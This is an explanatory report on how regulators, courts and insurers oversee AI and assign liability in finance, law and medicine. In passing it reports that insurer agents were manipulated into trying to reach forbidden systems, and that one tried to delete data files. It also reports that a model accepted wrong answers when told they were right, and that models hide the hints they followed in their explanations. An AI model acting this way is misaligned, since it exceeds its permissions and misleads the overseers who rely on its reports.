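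*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June regulators were asking about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term used in an October 2026 executive order. The framework's sixteen components include permitted uses, human control, testing, vendors and recovery from failures. Examiners may rate a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, instead of by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based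 agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The FDA's grid and the OCC's tiers both grade systems by permission and consequence because a supervisor can verify what a system is allowed to do by reading its access rights, but can't easily verify how well it reasons. This puts the most scrutiny where the supervisor's evidence is best. One weakness is that a bank can run many low-tier agents that together do as much damage as one high-tier agent.

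### International practices and British examples

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. It published a consultation report on AI in June 2026 and the final version on October 15. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final report's twelve practices. Four apply to the whole organisation and cover strategy and oversight from senior leaders, clear accountability, AI risk management, and regular updates to all of these. The other eight apply to each use of AI throughout its life and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, security and outside suppliers.

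Outside supervisors can check the compensating controls for systems that are hard to explain, such as narrower uses and comparison with a rival model. An examiner can confirm that a bank uses an opaque model only for loans below $10,000, or rerun the bank's comparison of that model with a scorecard, without understanding how the opaque model works.

The final version covers agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers in more detail. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval. In one of the report's cases, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A supervisor could ask any firm that uses agents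 for the results of a similar test.

Banks have worried more about how supervisors might use the practices than about their content. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, welcomed the consultation but argued that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive. The concern is reasonable, because supervisors can easily end up asking every small bank whether it does what one large bank did. But supervisors have little to enforce when practices are voluntary. The final version remains a voluntary framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks.

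Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on examples. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on December 1, sets out good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with firms and two testing schemes. In AI Live Testing, firms work with the FCA as they introduce a system to real customers. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms at an earlier stage computing power and data for experiments.

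Live testing gives a regulator much better evidence than documents, because its staff can see how a system performs before it reaches every customer. But firms volunteer for it, so the FCA probably sees more careful firms than careless ones. Examples of poor practice from ordinary supervision help to correct this. Each example shows what the regulator thought of one arrangement and doesn't set a minimum standard, so firms still have to judge how it applies to them.

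### Why legal regulators look at the lawyer

Courts and bar associations supervise lawyers, but no body tests legal research tools before lawyers may use them. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' confidences when they use it, and check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Partners must also make sure the people they supervise do the same.

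A court can verify much of this from the filing. If a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge can tell, without access to the model, that the lawyer failed to check it. This takes little effort and works for any tool, including those released after the rules were written. It also lets the lawyer, who knows the case, decide how to prevent errors.

Each court sees one filing at a time, so it can miss a fault that affects many filings. Suppose a research tool used by 500 firms tends not to flag decisions that a higher court has overruled. Fifty judges in different cities might each criticise one lawyer for carelessness without learning that the tool had the same fault every time. A medical device maker has to report serious problems to the FDA, which can then look for a pattern. Legal technology companies have no equivalent duty to report to a court or bar association, and they don't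 have to publish error rates.

Regulators can examine an AI system when they license a firm built around it. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The regulator checked how the firm would monitor the system, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval for each step and can't suggest case law, where the risk of made-up cases is high. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces. The regulator could set these conditions in advance because it was licensing a single firm to do a narrow task.

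### The AI Act's duties and dates

Unlike most of the texts above, the EU AI Act creates binding duties for high-risk systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A developer has to manage risks throughout the system's life and show that its training and test data suit the purpose. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions, provide for human oversight under Article 14, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security. After release, it has to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

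Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Lenders that score people's creditworthiness must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

Who checks a developer's compliance depends on how the system is used. For credit scoring and for systems that help judges, the developer checks its own system against the Act and declares that it conforms. An independent body has to examine a diagnostic tool that needs outside certification as a medical device. That body can ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has tried all other reasonable ways to verify conformity.

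Public authorities get access in similar steps. They can see the documentation and the training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge conformity and if tests and checks based on the data and documents were insufficient. This order protects trade secrets and saves work, but it works only if an authority can tell when its tests are insufficient. In Goldwasser's example, the system would pass every test, so the authority would have no reason to ask for more.

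The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can request access to such a model through queries or other technical means, including source code. A law firm's research tool is usually not high-risk, but the Commission may still be able to inspect the general-purpose model inside it. It would examine the model's general risks, not its accuracy on a specific subject such as German tenancy law.

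The high-risk duties have been slow to arrive.

| Systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring, emergency triage and help for judges | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The duties mostly do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit scorer for years, and have a reason not to replace it with a better one. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and relying on device law instead, so the second date may matter less to hospitals than it appears.

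### Are human experts any easier to inspect?

The FDA's comparison with medical training raises an objection to much of this effort. Regulators cannot inspect a radiologist's reasoning directly either. They oversee doctors and lawyers through examinations, supervised practice and the threat of losing a licence, and the public mostly accepts the result. The objection is that examinations and supervised practice should also be enough for an opaque machine that performs at least as well as a person. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers is a double standard.

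The argument is right that a supervisor doesn't need to understand every step of an expert's thinking. It also explains why staged release is sensible, since junior doctors likewise take on harder cases as seniors see good results. But examinations work for people partly because experience has shown what a pass means. Norcini and colleagues reported in 2014 that, across about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under doctors who had trained abroad, each extra point on a licensing exam was associated with a 0.2% fall in patient deaths. A similar score from a model would need its own evidence, because models combine abilities differently from people. GPT-5.4, for example, often accepted a wrong option when simply told it was correct, which few doctors who could pass the exam would do.

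Copies of one model also share their errors. Suppose 2% of doctors would overlook a particular sign of stroke. If 1,000 patients with that sign each see a different doctor, about 20 will go undiagnosed, and seldom fewer than 11 or more than 29. Now suppose a model always recognises 49 of 50 such signs and always overlooks the fiftieth. Its average miss rate across the 50 signs is also 2%, but if those 1,000 patients have the fiftieth sign, it misses all of them, and so would another copy asked for a second opinion. A test of ten of the 50 signs, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of leaving that one out.

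Like copies of a model, people can share errors, as surgeons did over radical mastectomy. But copies are easier to supervise. Testing 1,000 doctors on 3,000 cases each would take three million readings, while one test of 3,000 cases applies to every copy of a model if the copies have the same instructions and filters. Once someone finds an error, a single correction can reach every hospital.

That advantage lasts only until the next version. Most of what doctors learn after qualifying adds to what the examiners tested, but a supplier can replace a model overnight with one that is better on average and worse at something the old one did well. A licence for a model therefore has to specify the version and which changes require a new examination, much as the FDA's change plans do.

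People's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable in much the same way as a language model's. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. A language model does something very similar when it follows a hint and leaves it out of its explanation. An inspector can rerun the model on the same case without the hint, as many times as necessary, and see what changes, but can't repeat a case this way with a doctor, who would remember the first diagnosis.

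A doctor can volunteer information, for example by telling a colleague that an operation went badly before anyone else notices. Professional rules often require such candour. A deployer can instruct a model to report doubtful cases, but someone has to test those reports like any other output.

A doctor who might lose a licence has a reason to take more care with the next patient, but a penalty changes a model's behaviour only if the developer or deployer retrains, restricts or withdraws it. Licensing bodies can also act against individual doctors. Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1% of US doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. Some of them worked in risky specialties, but a medical board could investigate that 1% and leave the rest at work. A regulator that suspends a model removes it from every hospital at once. If thousands of patients depend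 on the model and the regulator has not already required hospitals to keep a tested alternative, the regulator may leave a known fault in place while the supplier prepares a correction.

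## Deciding who answers for an error

When a learned system contributes to a harm, a person or an organisation has to answer for it, because a regulator can suspend a model but nobody can usefully fine it, sue it or revoke its licence. Answering can mean accepting blame, paying compensation or facing professional discipline, and the same party doesn't always bear all three. For example, a hospital may have to pay for a mistake even though no one there was careless, and a court may punish a lawyer for a mistake that cost the client nothing.

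### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves and is responsible for the results, but an operator who ignores the manual takes over that responsibility. When a machine keeps learning, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can be blamed under the usual ideas of responsibility.

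Blame for an error depends a lot on whether someone has to foresee that particular error or only how often errors will happen. A hospital can't know which of tomorrow's letters will contain a wrong dose, but if it tested 300 letters and found 3 with a wrong dose, it can expect about ten in every thousand. People would blame a company that knowingly sold brakes that failed once in 10,000 stops, even though it couldn't predict which stop would be fatal.

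One reply to Matthias is that responsibility comes with the decision to deploy. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for having driven at all. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that any gap would result from people's choices about how to assign responsibility, not from the technology. This reply works well for the kinds of error a deployer could have expected, but less well for surprises, such as the discovery that training a model on insecure code could make it give hostile personal advice. It also doesn't settle how to divide the blame when a developer, a vendor, a hospital and a doctor each contributed a little to the error.

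Another reply is that liability need not follow blame. Employers pay for their employees' negligence even if they hired and supervised them carefully, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if no one proves carelessness. Strict liability compensates victims and gives whoever pays a reason to prevent further accidents. John Danaher objected in 2016 that it leaves a "retribution gap". People who have suffered a serious harm often want a wrongdoer punished, and if no one deserves punishment, they may seek to punish an innocent person.

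Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers could prevent gaps in responsibility by building in meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

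A system can meet both conditions without a person approving each action. A triage score that reliably puts the sickest patients first might do so if its manager knows where it fails. A doctor who clicks "accept" on a score without knowing what it predicts doesn't meet the tracing condition. The theory gives no threshold for how well a system must track people's reasons, and if the model is opaque, only testing can show whether it does. The theory is useful in practice because applying it requires an organisation to name the person who would answer for an error, and check what that person understands, before anything goes wrong.

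### Moral crumple zones

When no one decides who answers for an error, the nearest person often takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' serious mistakes more than on the automation that had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

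A doctor who has 29 seconds to check each letter becomes formally responsible for it by signing, although the hospital set the workload and the developer trained the model. Blaming a reviewer for a missed error is fairest when the reviewer had the time, information and authority to catch it.

### Lawyers who sign

By that standard, lawyers who file invented citations have a weak excuse, since looking up a case takes about a minute. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research. He was not admitted to that court, so a colleague signed the brief, and did so without checking it. The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

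The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of such decisions, which held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and leaves out mere allegations (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It doesn't cover every fake citation, and it is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

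The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth, though the latest figure may rise as more decisions come to light. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The fines may also have contributed by persuading more lawyers to check.

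Courts may also be missing less obvious errors. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who tracks Canadian cases, told Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026) that newer systems produce more realistic citations and cite real cases that are irrelevant to the argument. Zheng counted 7 Canadian decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. Self-represented people were responsible for 81% of them, so the totals are a poor measure of how carefully lawyers work.

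Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware recently found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based in the court's area who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Getting the brief late didn't excuse him from the duty to check it, though it may have helped him avoid a fine.

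The Supreme Court of Ohio went much further on November 24, 2026, when it indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. When a federal court ordered her to produce them, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include the four, and later offered three other cases in their place. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a contempt hearing. The federal court fined her $7,500, partly because her brief had also misrepresented seven real cases, but declined to hold her client in contempt.

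The fake citations were only part of the reason for the suspension. The lawyer had also neglected other clients, two of whom had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and by the time of her disciplinary hearing she had paid none of the penalties courts had ordered. The case is better evidence of how courts treat dishonesty and neglect than of the usual penalty for filing an unchecked brief. Conduct after the error seems to matter in other cases too. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

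Courts differ on how much responsibility the firm bears. The *Mata* judge penalised the firm along with the lawyers. Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but declined to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). If a court penalises only the person who signed, a firm that gives its staff an unreliable tool and too little time can escape punishment, which is the pattern Elish describes.

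Some courts now spell out the duty to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new rule in one US state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule adds little to lawyers' existing duties to the court, but it makes ignorance a less believable excuse.

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must usually prove that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury. The standard depends on what competent doctors do, so whether the AI was right matters less than one might expect. In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the possible combinations of AI advice and doctor's response under US law. The table lists those that end in injury.

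| The system recommended | The doctor | Liability likely? |
|---|---|---|
| standard care | followed the advice | no |
| standard care | rejected it and did something else | yes |
| unusual care | followed the advice | yes |
| unusual care | rejected it and gave standard care | no |

On this analysis, a doctor best avoids liability by giving standard care, whatever the system recommends. If the system correctly suggests an unusually high dose for one patient and the doctor refuses, the patient may suffer but would probably lose in court. The law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of its benefit when it is more accurate than they are.

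The standard can change as practice changes. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines diagnose some conditions better than doctors, malpractice law may effectively require hospitals to use them. Doctors would then have little reason to overrule the machine and fewer chances to develop the skill to do so. Microsoft's results on simulated emergency cases suggest that machines may soon outperform doctors on some diagnoses, but establishing this will take trials with real patients.

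Juries may not follow the lawyers' table. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. Participants were less likely to find the doctor liable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the system recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's chance of being found liable. Jurors seem to give some weight to the system's advice as well as to customary practice.

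In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions of each story differed only in the role of the AI. The table shows what share of participants sided with the patient.

| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
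| The AI missed it too, and how often it misses things | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and how often it raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overrules a correct alarm therefore takes a considerable legal risk. The easiest way to avoid it is to follow every alarm, including the false ones, which sends more healthy patients for further tests. Telling participants about false alarms removed the extra risk in the brain bleed case but only some of it in the lung cancer case. A hospital can give a jury its tool's error rates, but it must rely on the developer's figures unless it has measured those rates on its own patients.

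Participants in these experiments read short summaries online, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. Most real malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

A patient can also sue the hospital for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or staffing a system. American judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution if

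*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the reduction it brings in the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a five-minute check of a letter costs $15 of a doctor's time. Without it, one letter in 10,000 causes a $500,000 injury, and the check prevents 60% of these. It is then worth $30 a letter, so skipping it is careless. If a better model causes such an injury only once in 100,000 letters, the check is worth $3 and the hospital could reasonably spend the doctor's time elsewhere. To make this argument in court, it would need evidence for all of these numbers.

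### Senior managers in British finance

British financial firms must decide in advance who will answer for an error. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the requirement before it came into force.

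A case involving ordinary software shows how this can work when a supplier is at fault. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a bank regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. He could have demanded better evidence that the software would work, even though he didn't write it.

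*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA's board, tested the regime against five levels of AI autonomy. At the first three, a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or decides after receiving its recommendation. At the fourth, AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, and at the fifth it acts within set limits while a person monitors the results. The review judged that the regime works at the first three levels, becomes harder to apply at the fourth and comes under real pressure at the fifth, where the named manager is still accountable but may find it difficult to show that anyone had meaningful human control, a term the review takes from the debate that Matthias began.

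The review may be too confident about the third level. It acknowledges that accountability there may depend on people effectively challenging the AI's output, but the trials of human review described earlier suggest that people often fail to do so. A manager who relies on loan officers to question a model's recommendations should therefore have figures showing that they do.

None of the firms that responded to the review wanted a different model of accountability, but they did want to know what counts as reasonable steps for a system that changes over time and depends on outside suppliers. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this and expect firms to show how their controls work in operation, including those that detect when a system moves outside its expected limits. The review also gives a good reason for keeping responsibility personal. A firm racing to adopt AI may treat fines as a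 cost of growth, but a manager whose own career is at stake would find that harder to do. FCA rules also forbid insurance against FCA fines.

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the good and poor practices the FCA published in October reveal little about what it expects. On November 23, the FCA followed them with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

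The regime narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. If a manager took every reasonable step and an agent still caused a loss, the regulator has no case against that manager. The customer can still claim compensation from the firm, but Danaher's complaint that nobody deserves punishment would remain.

### Claims against developers

A person injured by a learned system may prefer to claim against the company that made it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. EU countries have to put the directive into effect through national law.

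The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and in judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself, so a hospital that fine-tunes a diagnostic model could unintentionally take on a developer's liability.

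Proving a defect in an opaque model would defeat most patients, and the directive helps them in several ways. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
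- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

If the case is so technical that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, they only have to show that a defect, or its link with the injury, is likely. The court must then presume that defect or link, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. For compensation, this deals with much of Matthias's problem, because the patient doesn't have to show what anyone foresaw or explain what happened inside the model.

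One defence relevant to learned systems still lets manufacturers escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Showing that the company itself did not know of the defect is not enough. A developer could hardly use this defence for invented citations or wrong doses, because these failures are familiar. Countries may also limit or remove the defence.

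The directive's biggest limit is that it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from an unfair loan refusal or a lost lawsuit. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Information also doesn't count as a product under the directive, so a company that makes a general chatbot might argue that a wrong medical answer is only information, like an error in a book. That argument would be harder to make for a tool sold specifically to calculate doses.

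The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected borrower or a law firm's client therefore has to rely on national law, which often requires them to prove what went wrong inside a system they have never seen.

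### Contracts and insurance

A deployer that pays compensation may try to recover it from its supplier, but the contract often limits or prevents recovery. In their standard terms, AI suppliers commonly tell customers to check outputs, promise little about accuracy and limit their own liability to the past year's fees. If a clinic pays $40,000 a year for a tool and loses a $2 million malpractice case over one of its errors, it can recover at most $40,000 under such terms, so it bears at least 98% of the loss even though the supplier controls the model.

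A large hospital or bank may be able to negotiate a higher limit on the vendor's liability, notice of changes and access to test results. A lawyer in sole practice has to accept the standard terms or use another product. In the EU, such terms don't bind an injured patient, because a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the new product liability directive.

Insurance spreads the remaining losses, but insurers have become wary of covering AI. Many older policies don't mention it, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure what is covered. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available for standard US business liability policies, and the large insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. Insurers worry about the shared errors described in the previous section. They can price mistakes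 that doctors make independently, but one faulty update could produce a thousand claims in the same week.

An insurance exclusion can leave the professional without cover and the victim without compensation. England reduces this risk for solicitors' clients by requiring every firm to carry insurance on minimum terms that allow only a short list of exclusions. Where the law sets no such terms, a deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers errors in AI output that a professional has approved. Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI that performs worse than promised, so they have reason to ask for test results before setting a price.

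### One wrong dose

Suppose a hospital in an EU country starts using a new letter-drafting tool in 2027. A vendor built it on another company's language model. In May, the vendor moves to a newer release of that model. A few days later, the tool drafts a letter for a patient who takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The draft gives the right dose but says to take it daily. The doctor signs it, the patient follows it, and the overdose puts the patient in intensive care. The damages come to €300,000.

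| | Vendor (developer) | Hospital (deployer) | Doctor (professional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have known | that the release had changed, and that daily methotrexate is a well-known danger | that the tool had changed, if the contract required notice | the right schedule, from the patient's record |
| Could have changed | the date of the update, the instructions and the filters | the rules on outputs, the time for checking and the choice of tool | this letter |
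| Would want to prove | that it tested the release on cases like this one | that it tested the tool and gave doctors enough time | that they checked the letter as carefully as conditions allowed |
| Needs a record of | test results, releases and reports from other hospitals | notices of updates, its own tests, workloads and errors caught | the draft, the signed letter and the pages they opened |

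The doctor's position is weak, because a competent doctor who read the letter should have noticed a daily dose of methotrexate. In most countries the hospital, as the employer, will pay for that negligence. But if the records show that the doctor had 120 letters to check in an hour, the hospital was careless too. It could also, at almost no cost, have written a rule that blocked any letter containing the words "methotrexate" and "daily" until a pharmacist had looked at it.

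The patient can also claim against the vendor under the directive. If the vendor discloses tests in which the new release confused weekly and daily doses, those tests will support the claim that the tool was defective. If it refuses to disclose its tests, the court will presume a defect. The doctor's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient. The vendor can try to recover part of the money afterwards from the hospital, or from the company that supplied the model if that company was at fault.

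If the patient sues only the hospital, the hospital pays €300,000 and seeks reimbursement from the vendor, whose contract limits its liability to one year's fees, say €50,000. The hospital or its insurer bears the other €250,000. Who pays therefore depends on whom the patient sues and on a contract clause the patient never saw, even though each party acted the same way in both versions.

An error that is harder to spot would shift some of the blame away from the doctor. If the draft had given the methotrexate correctly but left out a warning about kidney function from page 300 of the record, the doctor could hardly have found the omission in five minutes, and a negligence claim against them would be much weaker. More of the responsibility would fall on the hospital for relying on such a short review, and on the vendor for a tool that omits warnings from long records.

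Working out who is responsible requires the exact input, the draft, the release and instructions in use, and the doctor's edits. Running the tool again a year later won't reproduce the letter if the vendor has retired the release. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping high-risk systems' logs is too short, because the patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the only evidence that the error began with the update.

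If a law firm's tool overlooks a deadline in a contract or a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, the loss is purely financial and the directive doesn't apply. The client can sue the law firm, which owed them a duty of care. The borrower may have a claim under credit or discrimination law, and in Britain the regulator could ask the responsible senior manager what steps they took. Neither the client nor the borrower usually has a contract with the developer, so the firm or bank has to pursue the developer, subject to any liability limits it accepted when it bought the tool.
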